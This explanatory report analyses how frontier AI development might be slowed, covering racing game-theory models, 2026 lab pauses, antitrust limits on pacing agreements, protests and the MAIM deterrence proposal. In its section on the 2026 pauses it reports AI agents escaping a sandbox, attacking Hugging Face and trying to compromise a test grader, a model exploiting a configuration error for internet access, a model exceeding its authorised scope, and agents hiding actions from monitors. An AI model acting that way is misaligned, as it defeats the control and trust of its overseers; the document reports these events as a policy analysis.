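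When one of three developers cuts back slightly, the other two slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so the other two don't react.

The 69-month figure is sensitive to the inputs. By Gan's formula, the best common rule takes about 48 months if the risk of racing is 25% instead of 75%. The rule lengthens the period to 63 months if racing developers would need 9 months, and to 84 months if they would need 36. The calibration fails when the racing period is under about 13 months or the risk is under about 12%, because no strength of contest would then make three developers settle at a 50% research share.

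Two other features of the model favour a long delay. Developers can leave almost all of their compute to customers and safety research for nearly six years, yet compute still doubles every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold. Their payoffs also omit the benefits consumers would miss during the wait and the harm a catastrophe would do to everybody else. The gap between the racing pace and the pace under the common rule is large in every variation that Gan reports, but the figure of 51 extra months deserves little weight.

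### Would a shared catastrophe deter anyone?

Developers in Gan's model slow down when the danger grows, although not enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to them at all. Tan considers two players who can each deploy AGI worth V at a cost of I. The AGI works safely with probability π (here a probability, not Gan's prize share). Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The follower gets a share S of the prize and the leader gets the rest, so their expected payoffs are

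Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. The player prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), but deployment is worth its risk only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, because players there deploy even though they expect doing so to leave them worse off.

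Suppose that deployment costs 1, has an even chance of working and gives the follower nothing, and that a catastrophe causes a loss of 10. Each player then races to deploy once AGI is worth 2, although deployment is not worth the risk until AGI is worth 12. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the second threshold to 22 but leaves the first at 2.

The incentive is even stronger for a player that believes it is the safer of the two. If it puts its own chance of success at 60% and its rival's at 50%, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 10, it will deploy for any positive V. Such a player hurries because it fears catastrophe and would rather run the risk itself than leave it to someone less careful.

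Grace reached a different conclusion with a simpler game. Each of two players chooses whether to build AI, which costs 1 unit. If either builds, there is a probability d that everyone loses 10 units in a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, a player who built alone takes 10 units from the other. Her prose gives the following expected payoffs to a player:

| | The rival builds | The rival refrains |
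|---|---|---|
| The player builds | −1 − 10d | 9 − 20d |
| The player refrains | −10 | 0 |

Building is a player's best choice whatever the rival does when d is below 45%, and it is never the best choice when d is above 90%. Between those values, each player does best by copying the other, so both racing and mutual restraint are stable. At a d of 50%, two players who race each expect to lose 6 units, while two who refrain lose nothing.

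Raising the harm of a catastrophe from 10 to 100 units shows why the two models disagree. A player whose rival is certain to build should still build whenever d is below 90%, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect that choice, as in Tan's model. But a player whose rival is holding back should now refrain once d exceeds about 8%, instead of 45%. The size of the catastrophe matters a great deal as long as each player's restraint can prevent it, but Tan assumes that it can't because the rival will deploy anyway.

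Tan defends that assumption as describing a race already under way, and contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose before the race begins. In that model, restraint is stable once the expected harm from catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Which assumption fits AI depends on whether developers can credibly stop, and a common rule with reliable checks is one way to make that possible.

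When there are more than two players, Tan expects the catastrophe term to cancel between every pair. Cutting five rivals to two would then change nothing, and the leader would weigh the danger properly only if the last rival were removed. Setting every rival far back would temporarily have a similar effect. Tan finds the same temporary effect when monitoring shows that a rival is far from deployment, but warns that monitoring could provoke a last-minute rush by a player who sees that it is about to lose.

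Tan's own remedies change the payoffs for everybody. If the follower received half of the prize, neither player would gain by going first. In the example above, a share of about 45% would be enough to delay deployment until the risk was worth taking for the two players combined. A financial penalty on whoever deploys an unsafe system would have the same effect if it equalled twice the cost of the catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much, but a smaller penalty would still help.

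The game changes further when firms can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, but danger grows once that firm goes above it. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

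When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, only pacing survives among the equilibria in which firms respond to the current state of the race: the leader pauses if it gets too far above the threshold, and a firm that is behind catches up. At intermediate levels either pattern can sustain itself. Joint pacing pays both firms better than joint racing once the effective hazard reaches

(1 − g)(α − β)

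Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. A firm's own progress at full speed adds α to the growth rate of its profit, and its rival's progress at full speed subtracts β. If racing made both firms' profits grow by 10% a year and safety advanced at half the firms' maximum speed, the threshold would be a hazard of 5% a year. Each firm accepts a pause because it values its future profits and expects its rival to accept the pause too.

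This result is more hopeful than Tan's, but it also requires firms to see each other's progress soon enough to respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that knowledge of capabilities increases danger. Teams in their model make one irrevocable choice, so knowing that a rival is close only makes them cut corners. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reward restraint and respond to cheating. Transparency therefore looks more useful as part of a continuing agreement than as a substitute for one.

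In the intermediate range, a government might need only a temporary rule to slow the firms down. If both already prefer joint pacing, the rule could move them to it and give each a reason to continue after it ends. In the low-danger range, the rule would need permanent enforcement, since both firms would return to racing as soon as it ended.

### Rules that help less than they seem to

A rule that requires more safety research does not necessarily slow AI development. In Gan's model, raising every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of compute makes progress less dangerous, and developers respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. By Gan's formula, this shortens the takeoff from 18 months to about 16. The risk of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, but a common rule on speed with the same safety share would reduce it to 4%. Gan makes the same criticism of the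 voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit the pace of development.

A speed limit can also fail if nobody learns how to make AI safer during the delay. Without safety learning, each extra month in Gan's model only prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous, so even a perfectly enforced limit raises the risk. The same would be true of a delay from attrition. Pauses in Fudenberg and Koh's model also work only because safety keeps improving while capability stands still.

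More restraint can be the best response to a racing rival when safety research spreads. Grace built a spreadsheet model in which two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and half of each player's safety work also helps the other. In one of her examples, misaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts everything into capabilities. The player still does best by putting everything into safety. This gives up any chance of finishing first, but making the rival's likely victory safer is worth more than trying to win without precautions.

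Openness about capabilities could, in theory, slow a race without any limit on speed. If every developer in Gan's model published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would take into account all the danger its research added. They would all choose the same pace that the common rule would set. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, so the leaders would keep competing over whatever they kept private. Publication also helps foreign developers who haven't agreed to anything.

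## What happens when one developer is blocked or pauses?

Closing the leading developer for good delays the field by that developer's lead, but a temporary halt can gain even less. If the leader is L weeks ahead and halts for T weeks while its rivals keep their pace, the delay is the smaller of the two numbers:

min(T, L)

If the leading developer is seven weeks ahead and pauses for 11 days, the field is delayed by 11 days. If it pauses for six months, the field is delayed by only seven weeks, because the next developer has caught up by then. If every developer pauses, the field is delayed for the full length of the pause.

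The formula ignores how rivals react. In Gan's model, rivals slow down slightly when one developer holds back, but they might also hire its staff and win its customers. Cases since 2018 give some idea of which happens, although none involved permanently closing a frontier developer.

### Staff and scientists against one project

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google became one of the contractors. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the work in 2018, and some resigned. That June, Google told staff that it would let the contract lapse in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

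The employees got what they wanted from Google, but Maven continued. Palantir, Anduril and other companies took on work for the project, and by 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's contract for the Maven software had risen to about $1.3 billion. The Defense Department still wanted the system and could pay for it, so one supplier's refusal mostly changed who earned the money. Google's departure may have delayed Maven by some months, since few companies had comparable AI staff in 2018, but nobody has measured the delay. It didn't lead to a general rule against such work either. The ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020 still permit it, and Google dropped its own weapons pledge in February 2025.

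A boycott of KAIST, a South Korean technical university, ended much faster. KAIST had opened a centre for military AI with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. In April 2018 more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or collaborate with it until it promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. KAIST's president made that promise within days, and the researchers called off the boycott.

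The boycott's organisers gave up almost nothing, while the university had a lot to lose because its research depends on foreign colleagues. But KAIST said it had never intended to build such weapons, so the boycott may have stopped nothing. The centre stayed open, and KAIST's promise did not bind Hanwha or any other university.

### Protests, lawsuits and local opposition

In September 2025, protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. Neither company stopped its work. One of the London strikers had asked only that DeepMind's chief executive say the company would stop releasing frontier models if its competitors did the same. Such a promise would have been a small concession for DeepMind, and it would have made a joint halt slightly easier to arrange.

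Lawsuits have cost companies far more. Authors sued Anthropic for copying pirated books, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay them $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works. That same month, the company announced it had raised $13 billion, nearly nine times as much. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the case made pirated books an expensive source of data but did not stop training. The settlement also set no precedent for other developers. One of the most prominent suits of 2026 opposes restraint, accusing four companies of conspiring to slow AI down.

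Local opposition to data centres has stopped more projects than protests at company offices have. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition in the United States, found that opponents blocked $18 billion worth of data-centre projects and delayed another $46 billion worth between May 2024 and March 2025. In the second quarter of 2025 alone, it counted $98 billion worth of blocked or delayed projects. About two-thirds of the 30 projects that faced protests that quarter were blocked or delayed.

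These sums overstate the effect on AI. A delayed project may open only a few months late, and many data centres do work unrelated to frontier training. Developers also move or redesign their projects. When Tucson's city council unanimously rejected Project Blue, a large data centre project, in August 2025, the developer kept its site outside the city limits and switched to a cooling system that uses less water. The measured frontier rose at its usual pace throughout this period. But data centres take years to plan and build, so any shortage of computing power would show up later.

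Residents usually object to noise, water use and electricity bills, and would be content to see the building go elsewhere. A state can restrict development over a wider area than a town can. The pause on grid approvals that Texas began in August 2026 affects every developer that needs such an approval there, which makes it a policy lever within the state. Nationally, it still resembles attrition, because developers can build in the other 49 states.

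The federal government has also blocked single developers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls. The order created an informal standard, which officials then applied to OpenAI. They judged that GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and split access into restricted tiers. The order stopped Anthropic from selling the two models but did not stop its research on the next ones. Anthropic regained access to its market, and on 1 September Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on Epoch's index.

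### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses began with an accident in July 2026. During a test of how well AI agents could exploit software flaws, about 1,200 agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and also tried to compromise the system that graded the test, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

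On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning for models meant for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources to safety. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

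In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

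Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks in the summer. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had gone further and postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | Position in early December |
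|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks in August | Over |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Over |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | Over |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date set | GPT-6.2 Astra is out instead |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks in the summer | No longer the main restriction |
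| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks from November | Still in force |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it detects misuse better | Still in force |

Rivals kept releasing models during these weeks instead of waiting. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second halt, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before OpenAI resumed. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Anthropic's delay. The companies had trained these models earlier, so the releases do not show that anyone sped up in response.

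OpenAI did not lose its position after its August pause either. GPT-6 Astra took first place on Epoch's index within a week of the hold on the largest run ending. Over the next three months or so, the frontier rose at nearly twice its usual pace. By the formula above, OpenAI's second pause could have delayed the field by at most 11 days. The actual delay may well be zero, since the company can pause one stage of training while it continues with others.

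Anthropic's delay is longer, but it too affects a single stage. The company is continuing its small-scale research and will extend the delay if security and alignment are not good enough by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of the delay's effect on Anthropic, but because its competitors are so close, the field may lose much less than six weeks.

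The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, as Parekh noted in *AI* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence that a slowdown need not ruin a listed company.

The pauses look more useful judged by what the companies did with the time. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions hidden from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though neither group had checked. In Gan's terms, such work lowers the danger per month, and a developer can do it even if its pause delays nobody else.

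### Promises to stop

OpenAI and Anthropic both made promises in advance about stopping. OpenAI's 2018 charter says that if another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

If a leader and a follower merged their efforts in this way, the follower would no longer have a reason to cut corners. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the rival is careful enough and close enough, and each developer tends to think itself the safest. The promise also doesn't cover a race among eight companies, where six others would remain after the merger. Altman supports evaluators and a slower pace, yet in September OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic for first place.

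Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 the company narrowed this commitment. It would now delay a potentially catastrophic system only until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to FoxxeLabs' news digest *Anthropic Weakens Safety Commitments as Competitive Pressures Mount, While Cross-Industry Collaboration Advances*.

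The arithmetic partly supports Anthropic's decision to limit its promise to cases where stopping would gain time, because a pause by a developer without a lead gains the field none. But leads are now so short that almost no developer can claim a significant one, and the promise restrains nobody in a close race. The old version also addressed a risk that this calculation omits, which is that a developer with bad safeguards can cause a catastrophe even if another developer is ahead.

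In June 2026 the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, gave a different condition, saying that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. It conceded that a lone pause would only change who the front-runner was (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The November delay goes beyond that position, since no rival had agreed to match it.

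### From one company's restraint to a joint one

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) tries to move from restraining single projects to restraining the whole field. He gives two reasons for acting now. AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors (recursive self-improvement), and the Hugging Face attack showed how misaligned agents behave in a group. He thinks a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He saw little point in the pause campaigners wanted in 2023, because safety researchers could learn too little from the models of that time. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

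His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

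The first step is meant to make the others possible. A company that suspects its rivals of cheating has no reason to slow down, but evaluators inside every company could reassure it. Joint pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model also depends on companies being able to see what their rivals are doing.

For the second step, Holland & Knight suggest an agreed checkpoint. A model that can break into software on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer went further. Companies could also limit the compute in a training run, the type of run, or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step, which concerns relations with China, has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The article says the plan's speed limit would be hard to verify, because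 satellites can count missiles but nobody outside a data centre can tell whether its computers are training a successor model or answering users' questions.

Altman promised on the same day that OpenAI would bring in evaluators too, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right", as Zee News (2026) reported. Musk thought, however, that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases reduces misuse and gives trailing developers less to copy, but it does not delay dangerous capabilities inside the laboratory, and it makes the leading developer harder to identify.

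Eleven weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained how he expects one company's conduct to change that of others. Anthropic asks recruits who chose it for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says rivals almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He also admits that a company has more influence when it leads, but that leading speeds up the field. His examples come from his own company and concern practices that would set a company back less than losing a race.

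Anthropic's newest practice is a trial waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research to make later models more capable, but it may use it immediately for safety and security work. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which suggests that Anthropic is less willing to wait that long alone.

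The evaluators have started work, but with less access than the plan described. Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives evaluators an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence, reporting that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. If a rival doubts the evaluators, their reports give it no reason to slow down.

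The same magazine quotes Amodei as saying that regulating all American frontier companies is the most effective method, because it also covers companies that would not agree voluntarily. He still opposes a full pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that careful developers can build it safely.

### What competition law lets rivals agree

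American competition law is an obstacle to the second step. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering the justification, including deals between competitors to limit output. An agreement to stop developing products looks very much like such a deal.

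| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| One company pauses by its own decision | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Rivals share information about security threats | Low, since the authorities have said that the law allows it for cybersecurity |
| Rivals fund safety research together and set their own timetables | Moderate to low |
| Each company hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failed test stops another's work |
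| Rivals agree when they will all stop | High, because a court may condemn it automatically |
| A statute orders all of them to stop | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Voluntary arrangements that could cause more delay tend to carry more legal risk. Felstead points out that the commitments, notification, checks and penalties for cheating that would make a pause hold would also prove in court that an agreement existed. His example of an automatic pause comes from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops and notifies the other developers. The others then stop work on similar models until somebody has investigated the danger and brought it within agreed limits.

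Safety may be a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition serves the public. A judge might treat a risk of mass death differently, but company lawyers still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general can also sue even if federal officials promise not to.

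Four consumers filed a class action on 18 September accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The case relies almost entirely on public statements, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from the government, which the plaintiffs treat as evidence that he knew the legal risk. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, which they treat as evidence of intent. A judge has refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. No court has yet decided whether the four companies agreed to anything.

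The government has shown little interest in a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, also objected to letting a few commercial allies write the rules under a waiver.

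Their suspicion has a basis. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. An agreed pace would protect whoever is ahead when it starts, and large companies can more easily afford expensive rules. Companies can have these incentives even if the danger is real, so the incentives are a reason for someone else to set the terms, not for the field to keep its present speed.

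Some lawyers think the companies need no antitrust exemption for most of what they want to do. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, sees several ways they can already work together on safety, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. OpenAI's chief lobbyist also saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, and the three companies had already been doing so for weeks. They have also worked on an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

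But joint safety work does not by itself slow anyone, as Gan's model illustrates. The disputed agreements are the ones that limit speed, and new federal guidance could make some of them legally safer. The authorities withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, according to the American Action Forum, and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely to come soon.

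### How pressure on one company can spread

The best argument for pressure on single companies is that it may lead to a rule for all of them. Campaigners can rarely get a law passed at the outset, but they can make one company's conduct expensive or embarrassing. If that company then accepts a restriction, it has a commercial reason to want the same restriction on its rivals. Amodei's position in November closely fits this pattern, as Anthropic had delayed its own model and was asking Congress to bind every developer.

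The cost of fighting local opposition can have a similar effect. A developer that faces a different fight in every county may prefer one national standard, even a strict one. But it may equally lobby for a national law that overrides the counties, so opposing projects one by one can result in weaker rules.

Information is probably the more reliable benefit. Before July 2026, AI agents acting together against their developer's wishes was mostly a forecast. Investigations of the Hugging Face attack documented it happening, and OpenAI's pauses showed that the company took it seriously. On 4 September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws cited such behaviour in a letter released by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe. Amodei's essay, matching promises from OpenAI and a voluntary accord at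 the White House all followed within the month.

It is hard to say how much of this the pauses caused. The accident came first, employees of several companies had already published a joint letter about pacing, and officials were restricting models before OpenAI stopped anything. Protesters and local opponents of data centres may have contributed by making AI a political issue, but no study separates their influence from that of the other factors.

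The same events have led some politicians to demand more than the companies offer. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that Casar answered Amodei's second essay by saying that laws are better than blog posts. According to Punto Informatico, a law on AI development has a better chance in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, although President Trump could veto it.

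## Can sabotage or violence stop AI projects?

Letters, boycotts, lawsuits and votes have cost AI companies money and changed some of their plans, but they have not forced a frontier developer out of the field. Some people who fear AI might conclude that force would work better. Private groups and governments could both try it, but their chances of success are very different.

### Private violence

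In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Branwen concludes that a small violent group could not hold back computing. He argues that terrorists struggle even against unprotected civilians, whereas companies that have invested billions in a site can easily afford to guard it. If one attack did succeed, the rest of the industry would pay for better protection, which would cost little compared with the investment at risk. Companies would also rebuild elsewhere and produce more at their other sites, so any delay would be temporary.

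Branwen also doubts that such a group could function. Terrorist groups tend to change their demands, refuse compromises and provoke a backlash, and he thinks their members are often looking for companionship more than for results. Governments cooperate well against groups that cross borders, as they did against al-Qaeda. A group opposed to faster computing would have particular trouble recruiting, because victory would look like nothing happening. Radical environmentalists could point to well-documented damage and had a sympathetic public, but they still managed little more than petty arson and vandalism.

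He expected few people to take dangerous AI seriously until somebody had built it. That now looks wrong, since members of Congress want to ban superintelligence. But he is still right that the first people to use violence will tend to be those who have overestimated the danger most, because people turn to violence as a last resort. This is a case of the unilateralist's curse.

Research on terrorism mostly supports his pessimism. Abrahms (2006) studied all 28 groups on the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations since 2001, comparing what they said they wanted with what they got. The groups had been active since 1978 on average, so they had had time to succeed. They achieved about three of their 42 policy objectives, or 7%. Groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets consistently failed, whatever their demands.

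The number of successful campaigns depends on what counts as success. The political scientist Robert Pape linked six of 11 suicide-terrorism campaigns to significant policy changes. Abrahms objected that Pape counted minor concessions, and that ten of the 11 campaigns targeted the same three countries. Later work found that minor concessions are fairly common. Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, examined monthly data on African civil wars and found that rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks were more likely to gain a place in negotiations and won more concessions.

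A review of the field, *The effectiveness of terrorism*, finds that violence can win a group a place in negotiations, but in studies covering hundreds of groups, only 7% to 13% achieved some or all of their stated aims. About 40% ended because the police broke them up. Larger groups did better, and groups with very ambitious goals did worse. One of the review's successes is the Jewish armed campaign against British rule in Palestine, where Britain was already losing interest in staying and could not sustain enough repression to defeat the campaign.

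Violent opponents of AI would be in nearly the opposite position. They would be few and their aim enormous, and the American and Chinese governments both regard AI as vital. Even if an attacker ignored governments and closed the leading developer for good, this would probably delay AI development by only weeks, because the developer's competitors are now so close behind.

Attacking an AI company would be morally objectionable even if it were more likely to work, because it would endanger people who have broken no law, some of whom work on making AI safe. Self-defence requires an imminent threat and no reasonable alternative to force, so expecting AI to kill everyone is not enough to justify an attack. Nobody can show that a particular engineer poses such a threat or that hurting the engineer would avert it, and people can still oppose AI lawfully. If a forecast were enough to justify violence,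 anyone who predicted a catastrophe could claim a right to kill.

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to an outside gate but hurt nobody. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. He faced state charges of attempted murder and arson, and federal officials called the attack domestic terrorism, according to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged*. In July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

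OpenAI had already locked down its headquarters in November 2025 after a person formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI expressed interest in physically harming its employees, according to Common Dreams' *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO* (2026).

Campaign groups including PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute quickly condemned the April attack. Stop AI said it did not condone any violence and that, as far as it knew, the suspect had never been associated with the group. However, he had apparently posted on PauseAI's chat server. According to The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026), a moderator there had warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban, and PauseAI has since removed him.

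The attack had no visible effect on OpenAI's progress, and five months later the company had the top model on Epoch's index. But the campaigners had to explain their connection to a man they had never wanted to represent them. Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but asked people to moderate their rhetoric as well as their tactics. If violence leads the public to see every warning about extinction as incitement, laws against dangerous AI will be harder to pass.

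### The logic of MAIM

Governments have intelligence services and armed forces, and unlike a terrorist group they can offer to stop in exchange for something. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that fear of these powers could restrain the AI race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has five steps:

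1. AI that does AI research without human help could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. A developer might run 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, a decade of it would take a year.
2. This would endanger every other state. The leading state might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, perhaps by neutralising its rivals' nuclear weapons, or it might lose control of its AI.
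3. Rival states would sabotage the project before it got that far, and the major powers are already capable of doing so.
4. Each state knows this, and therefore expects to lose any AI project that seriously alarms even one capable rival.
5. States hold back from bids for dominance, and superintelligence arrives later.

A state can respond with espionage, then escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks and wider hostilities. A state that starts with the milder responses can show how alarmed it is and leave time for negotiation. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

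Hendrycks and colleagues model the arrangement on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might have been more willing to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reach similar understandings not to fortify their AI projects. They also want states to tell one another how they would escalate a conflict, build large AI facilities away from cities and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections, since they could report whether a site complies without revealing its secrets.

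MAIM threatens to disable an AI project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that MAIM therefore needs neither a guaranteed second strike nor proof of who carried out the sabotage.

Its proponents see the standoff as temporary. States that want the benefits of better AI would have a reason to accept inspections, which could in time support an enforceable agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also reject a single national project to build superintelligence first, because they expect rivals to attack it. They think a treaty will hold only if states can back it with force.

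### Deterring every project or attacking one

Unlike attrition, which delays AI only when someone carries out an attack, deterrence works when the threat alone persuades governments to hold back. A single credible threat can restrain every project whose government believes it, including projects that nobody has started yet. To that extent, MAIM acts like a common rule with sabotage as the penalty.

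A simple calculation shows how credible the threat has to be. Let B be what a state would gain, compared with holding back, if its bid for superintelligence succeeded. Let C be what it would lose, again compared with holding back, if rivals sabotaged the bid, and let q be the chance that they succeed. The state does better to hold back if

q > B/(B + C)

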